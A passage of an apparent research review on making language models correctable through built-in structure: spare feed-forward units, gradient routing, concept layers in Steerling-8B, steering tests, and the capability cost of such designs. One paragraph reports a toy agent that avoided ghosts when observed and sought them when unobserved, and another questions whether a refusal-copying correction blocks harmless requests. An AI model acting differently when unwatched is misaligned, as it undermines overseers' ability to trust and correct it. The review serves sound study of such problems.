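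Oskin also compared the spare unit with a rank-one edit like ROME's. The smallest increase in loss that got B into the top ten was 0.0016 with a spare unit and 0.0681 with a simplified rank-one edit, about forty times as much. The full rank-one method, which optimizes the target value, ranked B first but added 0.611 to the loss. Both rank-one versions also made B somewhat more likely elsewhere. A rank-one edit changes the whole layer's matrix, whereas the spare unit has its own weights.

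This task is much simpler than correcting a fact, however. An association that made "English" follow "Darrieux" would favor "English" after every mention of her name, including in a question about her occupation. It would have no effect on a question that described her without naming her. Oskin partly addressed the first problem by adding an attention head that detects a second token, C, so that the unit responds to A only if C appeared in the previous 48 tokens. This worked in 28 of 90 attempts. Each new association also uses up a spare unit, whereas a rank-one edit does not.

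### Changing what each unit computes

Every feed-forward unit adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The output of GELU, the usual choice in Oskin's experiments, falls slightly as the sum increases toward −0.75, then rises. About 60 percent of the sums in the trained model were below that point, so increasing the sum often lowered the output.

Oskin trained similar models with two functions that always rise, sigmoid and softplus. A further model used units that perform explicit logic. Each of these units computes two values between 0 and 1, *A* and *B*, and writes

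A B c₁ + A (1 − B) c₂

so it contributes c₁ when both conditions hold and c₂ when only the first does. All of these models predicted text about as well as the GELU model.

The table covers two kinds of edit. The first makes an existing unit promote an extra token. "Maximum effect" is the largest increase in that token's score, and "side effects" measures how much predictions changed where the unit was inactive when the score was raised by the same amount, 3. The second installs a new association in a spare unit, and the last two columns show how often Oskin could do this with and without the most effective repair.

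| Units | Maximum effect | Side effects | Installed, no repair | Installed, best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 3.3–3.9 | 0.023–0.085 | 25% | 75% |
| Sigmoid | 6.3–8.4 | 0.006–0.041 | 1% | 33% |
| Softplus | 8.7–9.3 | 0.003–0.006 | 0% | 27% |
| Explicit logic | 10.1–14.3 | 0.003–0.005 | 0% | 33% |

The new units made existing parts easier to adjust but new associations harder to add. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so a newly installed one promotes its token everywhere. The repair has to add a threshold and change other units in the layer to subtract the unwanted constant. A GELU unit outputs 0 when its input is 0, and slightly less than 0 when its input is just below 0, so a threshold is enough.

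Conditional associations also did not need explicit logic. Oskin's "A now, C earlier" edit worked about as often with the logic units (31 of 90 attempts) as in the ordinary model (28 of 90), and the ordinary model distinguished more sharply between texts with and without C. These comparisons come from only two or three trained models of each type. The alternative models also had modified attention heads, so the activation function may not explain all of the differences.

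### Training a subject into its own region

Developers can decide in advance where a model will store something, instead of searching for a suitable part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) did this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. In normal training, every example produces a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by 0 or another chosen number, so that a labeled example mainly changes one region of the network.

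In one experiment, researchers routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in a language model's hidden state. That number also came to represent related words they had not routed, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Increasing it made the model write about California. The researchers knew from the start which number to change, whereas people have to find and test the features of a sparse autoencoder.

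The main use of routing is to remove knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to make it forget those that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra units, routed words from the forest stories to them, deleted the units after training, and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. They compared this method with filtering out the forest stories before training and with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished dense model to scramble its internal representation of a topic.

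When the labels missed some of the forest stories, routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after Cloud and colleagues retrained the models on 64 forest stories. In their explanation, which they call absorption, the units that labeled stories build in the special region also help predict the unlabeled forest stories, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from.

A stricter separation worked worse in another comparison, where one module processed only the labeled forest stories and a second module processed everything else. Deleting the first module removed the knowledge only if every forest story was labeled, because otherwise the second module learned about forests from the unlabeled ones. Absorption could not prevent this because it requires both modules to contribute to the same predictions.

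With complete labels, routing lost its advantage. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and routing matched RMU only after the researchers corrected for routing's general loss of ability. They also tried routing 20 words related to virology to one region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that region initially increased the loss more on ordinary text than on virology. After a short repair and some retraining on virology, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. So the virology knowledge was concentrated in the region, but the model also used the region for ordinary text.

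Routing can also separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to walk to diamonds on a grid and avoid ghosts, but the training program could only sometimes detect which one the agent had reached. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek out nearby ghosts when unobserved. With routing, observed episodes trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With 5 percent of the squares observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. This was a toy problem, and the researchers note that deleting part of a more complex agent may not leave coherent behavior.

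### How well removed knowledge stays removed

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a more exact version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small region for biology, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. Three rules governed the training:

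| Training text | Which parts make the prediction | Which parts learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Biology region only |
| Labeled as another subject | All except the biology region | All except the biology region |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

Setting the region to zero after training removes the model's knowledge of biology. To test how durable the removal was, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a normally trained model did.

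| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on a finished dense model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking therefore resisted relearning about seven times as long as RMU, and about as long as if the model had never seen the material. It also preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the stricter filter did. Its small lead over the weaker filter may not mean much, because the masked model had slightly lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two ended up relearning at about the same rate.

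In a separate experiment, they measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. Larger models stored a smaller share of the Spanish outside that region, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

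All of these results measure how well the model predicts text, and the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could get around the removal by supplying the missing information in the prompt.

For most corrections, a greater limitation is that masking can remove a subject but cannot replace a wrong answer with a right one. Developers also have to choose the subject before training. If they later find that a model flatters its users, they have no region to delete unless they had already labeled examples of flattery in the training data.

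## Do concept layers make language models easier to correct?

A concept layer allows more varied corrections to a language model than gradient masking does, because a person can raise or lower each concept's value while the model runs. But such a model usually also needs a residual channel, and it may rely on that channel so much that the named concepts have little influence on its text.

### Recognizing a concept and responding to it

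In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added concept layers to existing language models and called the results CB-LLMs. One of these models used 248 concepts to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The researchers deleted the concept "overpriced" so that the answer would depend more on the food than on the price, and 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of them (79 percent) did complain about high prices, so deleting one concept mostly affected the intended reviews.

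The other 564 changes look like spillover. A likely cause is the labeling, which set concepts associated with negative reviews to zero for every positive review, even one that complained about prices. The "overpriced" concept could therefore have come to partly mean "negative review". The researchers don't report how many of the 2,726 new answers were right.

For text generation, they placed a concept layer beside an unlabeled layer in Llama 3 8B, and the model predicted each token from both. The concepts were broad categories, such as sports or business news. They used adversarial training to keep this information out of the unlabeled layer. They trained a classifier to guess the category from that layer, and trained the layer to make the guesses uninformative.

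To test control, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. Another classifier checked whether the text fit the chosen category. The table gives percentages without and with adversarial training.

| Text | Categories | Recognizes category, without / with | Follows chosen concept, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 96.8 / 96.4 | 57 / 82 |
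| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.3 / 98.6 | 69 / 95 |
| News (AGnews) | 4 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 52 / 85 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 99.3 / 99.2 | 21 / 76 |

Adversarial training hardly affected recognition but greatly improved control. On DBpedia, the model trained without it recognized the category almost perfectly but followed the chosen concept only a fifth of the time. This supports the common objection that training a concept layer's values to match labels can make a model look interpretable even if those values do not determine its output.

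The experiment does not show that concept layers give more control than a dense model. Sun and colleagues list the fine-tuned dense Llama as not steerable, but people can also prompt or steer a dense model.

### How Steerling-8B divides its output

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, applies the same idea to tens of thousands of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model generates text by diffusion, filling in masked (hidden) tokens within a block in any order instead of strictly from left to right.

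Most language models compute the score of each possible token directly from the final hidden state *h*. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

- The known concepts, k̂, come from a library of more than 33,000 labeled subjects, tones and other properties. Each concept has a value between 0 and 1 and a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors multiplied by their values.
- The discovered concepts, û, work in the same way but have no labels in training. There are about three times as many of them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages.
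- The residual channel, ε, holds whatever is left, h − k̂ − û.

If W_y is the output vector for token *y*, the token's score is

score(y) = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

Suppose these three terms are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4 for the token "shares", giving a score of 3.5. If the known concept "investing" has a value of 0.8 and its vector has a dot product of 2 with the output vector for "shares", it contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score. Setting "investing" to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by 1.6, to 1.9.

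The labels come from an automatic annotator, which marks the concepts in each short passage but not the words that express them. Training therefore combines a concept's values at the individual tokens into one value for the passage:

passage value = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

If the values at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage value is about 0.93, so one clear mention is enough to match the label.

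To check whether people could understand the concepts, the company showed annotators the words most associated with each of 100 sampled concepts. The annotators found a recognizable concept in 55 percent of their responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. For a smaller group of concepts, they rated the library's names as fitting the words slightly better than names other people had written. Most concepts therefore have sensible names, but a user may still have trouble finding the right concept for a particular mistake.

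Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* starts with any transformer and adds the concept module after it. The transformer that computes *h* is dense, and no formula divides its computations into named parts.

### Turning a concept up or down

To steer toward a concept *c*, the company scales the concept's vector to length 1, giving a direction e_c. It then adds this direction to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onward:

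h ← h + γ e_c

The strength γ has to differ between concepts because some directions affect the output scores more than others. The company sets γ by dividing a fixed target τ by the largest amount that e_c can add to any token's score. If τ is 4, a direction whose largest effect is 0.5 gets a strength of 8, and one whose largest effect is 2 gets a strength of 2.

Suppression uses a negative γ and also lowers the scores of tokens associated with the concept. Simply subtracting the concept's direction would lower those scores but raise the scores of tokens that point the other way. When the company did this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The actual rule therefore ignores negative associations:

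score(v) ← score(v) − s × max(0, e_cᵀW_v)

Here *s* is the suppression strength. If "ISBN" has an association of 2 and "problem" has −1, a strength of 3 lowers the score for "ISBN" by 6 and leaves the score for "problem" unchanged. Simple subtraction would have raised that score by 3.

Some spillover remains because this part of the rule does not depend on context. For example, "Penguin", also the name of a publisher, is among the tokens that the publishing concept promotes most strongly. Suppressing the concept would also make the word less likely in a passage about the Penguin House at a zoo.

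### The company's steering tests

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reported an early test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The two averages were then combined using the harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

Steering raised the combined score from 0.029 to 0.997, but the test did not compare steering with the simplest alternative, asking for the concept in the prompt.

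*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes that comparison for a different sample of 72 concepts. The prompts contained the concept's name and description.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After a short further run, steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
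| After a short further run with steering practice, steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After the full further run with steering practice, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts had values that stayed near zero at every steering strength, even while the program was adding their vectors to the hidden state.

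The company then included steering in further training. It labeled individual tokens with the concepts they expressed, added each concept's vector at the matching positions, and trained the model on the sum of three losses:

loss = ordinary text loss − log(value of c) − log(total probability of words typical of c)

The second term adds a penalty of 3.9 if the concept's value is 0.02, but only 0.1 if the value is 0.9. The third term pushes the output toward words that express the concept.

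In the 10-billion-token run, ordinary training raised the combined steering score from 1.020 to 1.088, and steering practice raised it to 1.189. General abilities stayed about the same. The full 150-billion-token run ended with a lower score of 1.148, perhaps because steering practice made up a smaller share of the training, though the data also differed.

The final steering score is still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before the further training. The company did not retest prompting afterwards, and prompting may well have improved too, since even ordinary training had improved steering. The tests therefore provide no evidence that steering works better overall than prompting.

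The combined score can also hide uneven results because it uses averages over all the texts. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would the combined score, although no text did well on both. When the company calculated a combined score for each text and then averaged those scores, the final model scored 0.963, up from 0.843 before the further training.

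These tests measure whether steering takes effect, but not whether it fixes a mistake without disturbing other behavior. They also do not compare Steerling with a steered dense model. Other work uses stricter designs. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tests 100 concepts excluded from training and compares its method with steering vectors and LoRA, each fitted to 144 examples per concept. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) measures relevance and fluency over a range of steering strengths, showing the tradeoff between them.

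### Why exact arithmetic did not give control

The three parts of Steerling's hidden state always add up to the whole because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. They would still add up if every concept vector were random. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful or that the model depends on them much.

The formula also covers only the last step of the computation, the immediate effect of changing a concept's value on the scores at one position. Once the model chooses a token there, the dense transformer processes it and computes new hidden states for the positions still to be filled. The formula cannot predict how those states will change. Steering is even less predictable because it adds vectors inside the transformer, where later layers can amplify, alter or cancel them.

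This also helps explain why a third of the concepts did not activate. A small network in the model calculates a concept's value from *h*, while the concept's vector determines its effect on the output. For example, in a hidden state with two dimensions, the network might use only the first number while the vector points along the second. Adding the vector would then never raise the concept's value, however large γ was. The company's explanation is that concept vectors were never added during pretraining, so the model had not learned to respond to them. Laguna and colleagues similarly found that dense image networks responded much better to overrides after training on them.

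In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) extended the CB-LLM design to write reviews with four chosen attributes, including sentiment and type of cuisine. For each requested combination, they searched for internal concept values that the model's own classifiers would label as that combination. They found such values, but the generated text matched only 41 to 47 percent of the requested attributes, compared with 42.5 percent for random guessing. These values were three to seven times as far from typical training values as values that did produce the requested attributes.

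They then trained a small network to predict typical concept values from the requested attributes. With these values, the same models matched 55 to 76 percent of the attributes, even for a combination absent from training. The models could therefore be controlled through their concepts, but only with values close to those they had received in training, not with just any values that satisfied the concept classifiers.

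Steering toward several concepts at once may cause further problems. Steerling does this by adding the concepts' vectors, which assumes that their effects combine simply. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of vectors that each steered a common language model toward one task but together steered it toward an unrelated one. Another vector steered the model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt deliberately trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that this behavior is possible, not that it is common.

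### Suppressing harmful answers

Guide Labs came closest to testing an actual correction in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which describes two methods for handling harmful requests. One suppresses the concepts active in a harmful answer, and the other copies the concept values from a refusal ("I cannot help with that") into the model's response. Together they reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent without changing any weights.

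The company says this had a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. However, the fine-tuned model was a different model, a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, so the difference could come from the models rather than the methods. The company also reports no results on harmless requests, so it is unclear how often the correction blocks requests the model should answer. This matters because copying a refusal into every response would prevent many harmful answers but make the model useless.

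### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared Steerling with a dense model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on medical triage. They used 400 patient notes, of which 144 described a hazard that required action. A physician wrote half of the notes for the study, and the other half were real messages from patient care. They counted a hazard as detected if the model's answer contained an expected phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

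For Steerling, they identified 20 concepts whose values differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving out the case they were about to correct. They then set those concepts to fixed values. For Qwen, they calculated a steering vector from the average hidden states of the detected and missed hazards:

v = (average for detected − average for missed) / length of this difference

They added α × *v* to the hidden state at one layer. They also tried the same kind of vector one layer earlier, and they tried features from a sparse autoencoder.

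| Model and correction | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at the earlier layer, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
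| Qwen, vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones. Their best result under a fixed setting came from setting them to zero, which makes little sense as a way to detect more hazards. Their values already averaged only about 0.05, so this removed very little.

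Much of the change in Steerling's answers may have been due to chance. The baseline runs chose tokens partly at random, and Basu and colleagues mention removing this randomness only for some of the Qwen experiments. Steerling originally detected 36 percent of the 132 hazards in this comparison. If it had answered each case again with the same 36 percent chance of success, it would have detected about 30 hazards it had originally missed and missed about 30 it had originally detected. The actual numbers are not far from that.

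Steerling was also poorly suited to the task. As Nguyen notes, it was a base model, while the Qwen model had been further trained to follow instructions. Over all 400 notes, Steerling flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Overriding a concept can't give the model an ability it lacks. Basu and colleagues also describe the concept library as medical, but it is a general library that covers medicine among many other subjects.

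The study used an early release. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, later announced a version trained to follow instructions. The early release may already have had steering practice, since Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports 1.35 trillion training tokens, which equals the initial 1.2 trillion plus the full further run. But Basu and colleagues replaced concept values at the output instead of adding vectors inside the transformer, so they did not test the steering method that the company had practiced.

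The positive result for Qwen also calls for caution. The researchers calculated the Qwen vector from the same cases they tested it on, which gave it an advantage over the Steerling concepts. They did not test a random vector at α = 10. But at α = 5, a random vector fixed 3 cases and broke 9, while the calculated vector produced a net gain of 10, so the vector's direction probably mattered.

The scoring is a larger problem. Qwen often recommended urgent care in words the scoring list didn't include, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A more complete list raised its original detections from 65 to 105 of the 144 hazards. Many of the 79 supposed mistakes were therefore adequate answers in different words, and the vector may have changed Qwen's phrasing more than its judgment. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring did not bias their estimates because they scored answers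 the same way before and after steering. But they derived the vector from the difference between answers that matched the list and answers that didn't, so it could easily have captured wording.

The autoencoder result is weak evidence against such methods in general. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only the 400 notes, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. No result changed under any setting, even with random features, which is also odd because replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter at least a few answers.

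They also trained probes on Qwen's activations. The best probe ranked a hazard above a harmless case 98.2 percent of the time. They conclude that the model contained nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but often failed to act on it. However, the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages, so a probe could do well by recognizing writing style. Even at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, a probe reached 96.4 percent.

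Finally, the reported fixes and disruptions cover only hazards, so they don't show how many of the 256 harmless cases the vector turned into false alarms. A correction that made Qwen recommend an ambulance for everyone would have fixed all 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections.

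## What does built-in structure cost in capability, and does the cost grow with scale?

Correcting a model cannot give it an ability it lacks, as Steerling-8B's results on medical triage showed. If built-in structure makes a model less capable, people will have more mistakes to correct, and better ways to correct them may not make up for that.

### The argument from history

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research, gives the best-known reason to expect built-in structure to limit capability more as computation grows. Sutton argues that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in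 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Encoding knowledge also takes researchers' effort away from these methods. He lists objects and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

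His own examples leave room for some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in a symmetry by applying the same pattern detector at every position in a picture. The researchers in his examples also added knowledge to improve performance, so losing to a general method defeated their purpose. A concept layer meant to make a model correctable can still serve its purpose if it performs worse than a general method, as long as the loss in capability is small enough.

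### Fixed costs and growing costs

Researchers measure how a design responds to scale by training models with different amounts of computation and fitting a power law:

loss = a × C^(−γ)

Here *C* is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. With γ = 0.06, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13 percent. If structure raises *a* by 5 percent and doesn't change γ, the loss is 5 percent higher at every scale. If structure lowers γ, the gap widens as compute grows, but if it raises γ, the structured model eventually has the lower loss.

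Even if the gap doesn't grow with scale, closing it can be expensive. With γ = 0.06, a model whose loss is 5 percent too high needs about 2.3 times as much compute to make up the difference. The extra compute hardly matters for a small experiment, but for a leading laboratory's largest training run it would cost more than a second run.

### Language models with and without a concept layer

In its paper on Steerling-8B, Guide Labs fitted such laws to four families of language models. Two were ordinary, one generating text from left to right and one by diffusion, and the other two added Steerling's concept layer to those designs. For each family, Guide Labs chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each, giving smaller models more text so that all models at a given budget used the same total compute. All runs used the same source of text, optimizer, learning rate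 and batch size, and the concept library stayed fixed.

| Family | γ | Estimated lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.060 | 1.857 |
| Left to right, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.942 |

The last column comes from a second formula, in which the loss approaches a floor as compute grows. The two ordinary designs use different measures of loss, so losses can be compared only within each pair.

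Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the loss in capability does not grow with scale. But a change in the exponent makes the gap between two models change with compute. Taken literally, the table implies that concept models would overtake ordinary ones with enough compute.

The company doesn't claim this, and it gives a good reason for the steeper slopes. The smallest concept models have most of their parameters in a concept layer that they are too small to use well. That layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. The layer's share of the parameters therefore falls from 89 percent in the smallest model to 38 percent when the rest of the network has 200 million parameters, and to 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

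A made-up example shows how this distorts the fit. Suppose an ordinary model's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.61 when compute increases tenfold, which gives γ = 0.06. A concept model's loss is 10 percent higher at the first budget and 5 percent higher at the second, so it falls from 3.30 to 2.74. Its γ is 0.08, even though its loss is higher at both budgets. A slope like this shows that an initial disadvantage is shrinking, but it is little help in estimating how much worse the concept model will be once the gap stops shrinking.

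The compute budgets behind these fits also span only a factor of 17 for the ordinary families and 31 for the concept families, although the paper describes three orders of magnitude. The paper tabulates exponents instead of the difference in loss at equal compute, which would measure the penalty most directly. The results are reasonable evidence that the penalty does not grow quickly with scale, but much weaker evidence that it is small.

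### The full-sized model

The company then used its small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the right token roughly 10 percent less probability than predicted. That is a fairly good forecast for such a large increase in compute, though the simple power law would have missed by 0.47 nats. The test addresses whether concept models scale predictably, but it doesn't show whether they perform as well as ordinary models.

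Other training choices may account for some of the shortfall. The small models trained on a constant mixture of lightly and heavily masked text. Steerling-8B's first training stage shifted toward masking about 80 percent of the tokens, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. A second stage returned to the constant mixture, and the score recovered.

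The next table compares the finished model with other base models of similar size. Guide Labs averaged scores from seven tests. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
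| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

According to the company, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the other models on average, though they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The 10 percent figure is roughly right against the six models' mean score of 57.8, but Steerling-8B scores 14 percent below Llama 3 8B and 23 percent below OLMo 2 7B. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and it ranks last if that test is excluded. The second training stage, which included much more mathematics, raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

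These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept layer. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, so diffusion alone can't explain the gap, but the models also differ in training text, methods and compute. A fair test would need a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text and schedule without the concept layer.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the residual channel. Guide Labs trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters with and without it. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a passage from four choices, accuracy reached about 36 percent with the channel and 31 percent without it. Since guessing gives 25 percent, removing the channel eliminated nearly half of the model's improvement over chance. The loss was also clearly higher throughout without the channel. The company kept the channel, partly because it didn't know how the effect of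 removing it would change at larger scale. Any drop in capability from Steerling's concept layer therefore reflects a lenient version, which still lets information go around the concepts.

### Labels for a trillion tokens

The equal-compute comparison also leaves out the work of labeling the text. To build the concept library, Guide Labs used a language model with 24 billion parameters to write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. It grouped the tags into about 33,600 concepts, added short lists for tone and other properties, and trained a smaller model to recognize all of them. That model then labeled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

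Labeling the whole collection probably takes little compute compared with training Steerling-8B. The labeling model is built on a network with 0.6 billion parameters, and reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so labeling would take about 2 percent of the compute used for training. This estimate excludes the first round of tagging and any failed attempts.

The labels are also rough. When an AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the assigned concepts were to their passages, the average was 2.94, and the company counted a rating of 2 as a success. Developers have to choose the library's concepts before training. If they later want another concept, they would have to label the text again and train further, or hope that one of the unlabeled concepts fits.

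### Protein models with named properties

Labels are easier to get for proteins, because a program can calculate many properties from a protein's amino acid sequence. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids. The models used 718 concepts, including molecular weight and how strongly the protein repels water, alongside an unlabeled path.

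The table shows their perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 33 means guessing among all the possible tokens.

| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Properties supplied as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |

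Ismail and colleagues conclude that the concepts cause no significant loss of performance. Their results are encouraging, but it is hard to infer a trend with scale from them. The concept model did much better than LBSTER at the smallest size and slightly worse at the next. At the two largest sizes, the only comparison is with ESM2, which other researchers trained. ESM2 kept improving from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, while the concept model did not. This could be an early sign that the concept model is reaching a limit, or the test may have had little room to measure further improvement.

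In return, the concept models were easier to control. The researchers hid up to 25 amino acids in a protein, changed the value of one concept, and had the model fill them in. The chosen property changed about three times as much as in models that received the properties as input. Part of this advantage came from choosing which amino acids to hide. Targeted choices doubled the effect compared with random ones, and one of the comparison models had to use random choices. Still, the results suggest that a concept layer can improve control with little loss of capability where the concepts are measurable and closely tied to the output.

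### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are forced to zero. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading models.

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. One reason is that a wider network has more places to put each connection, so units have to share less. Scaling this way therefore helps, but it takes a lot of compute. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion possible positions, and the training method has to calculate an update for every position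 before selecting which weights to keep.

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. Graphics chips do most of their work on solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights break up. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that multiply such blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A more regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, can speed up these circuits, but at most twofold. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they argue that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because routing each weight individually takes extra space and wiring.

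A more modest aim is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. That is still some way off, because it remains hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Extracting sparse circuits from a finished dense model would avoid most of the compute needed to train a sparse model, and people could keep using the dense model. But they would then be using a sparse description to correct a dense network, and a correction based on that description would also have to work in the dense network.

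### Symmetries that hold exactly

Sutton's argument faces a harder test in physics and chemistry, where researchers know some of the structure for certain. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network *f* is equivariant if its design guarantees this for every rotation *g*:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

An ordinary network has to learn the rule from examples. Training it on randomly rotated copies of the data, a form of data augmentation, helps.

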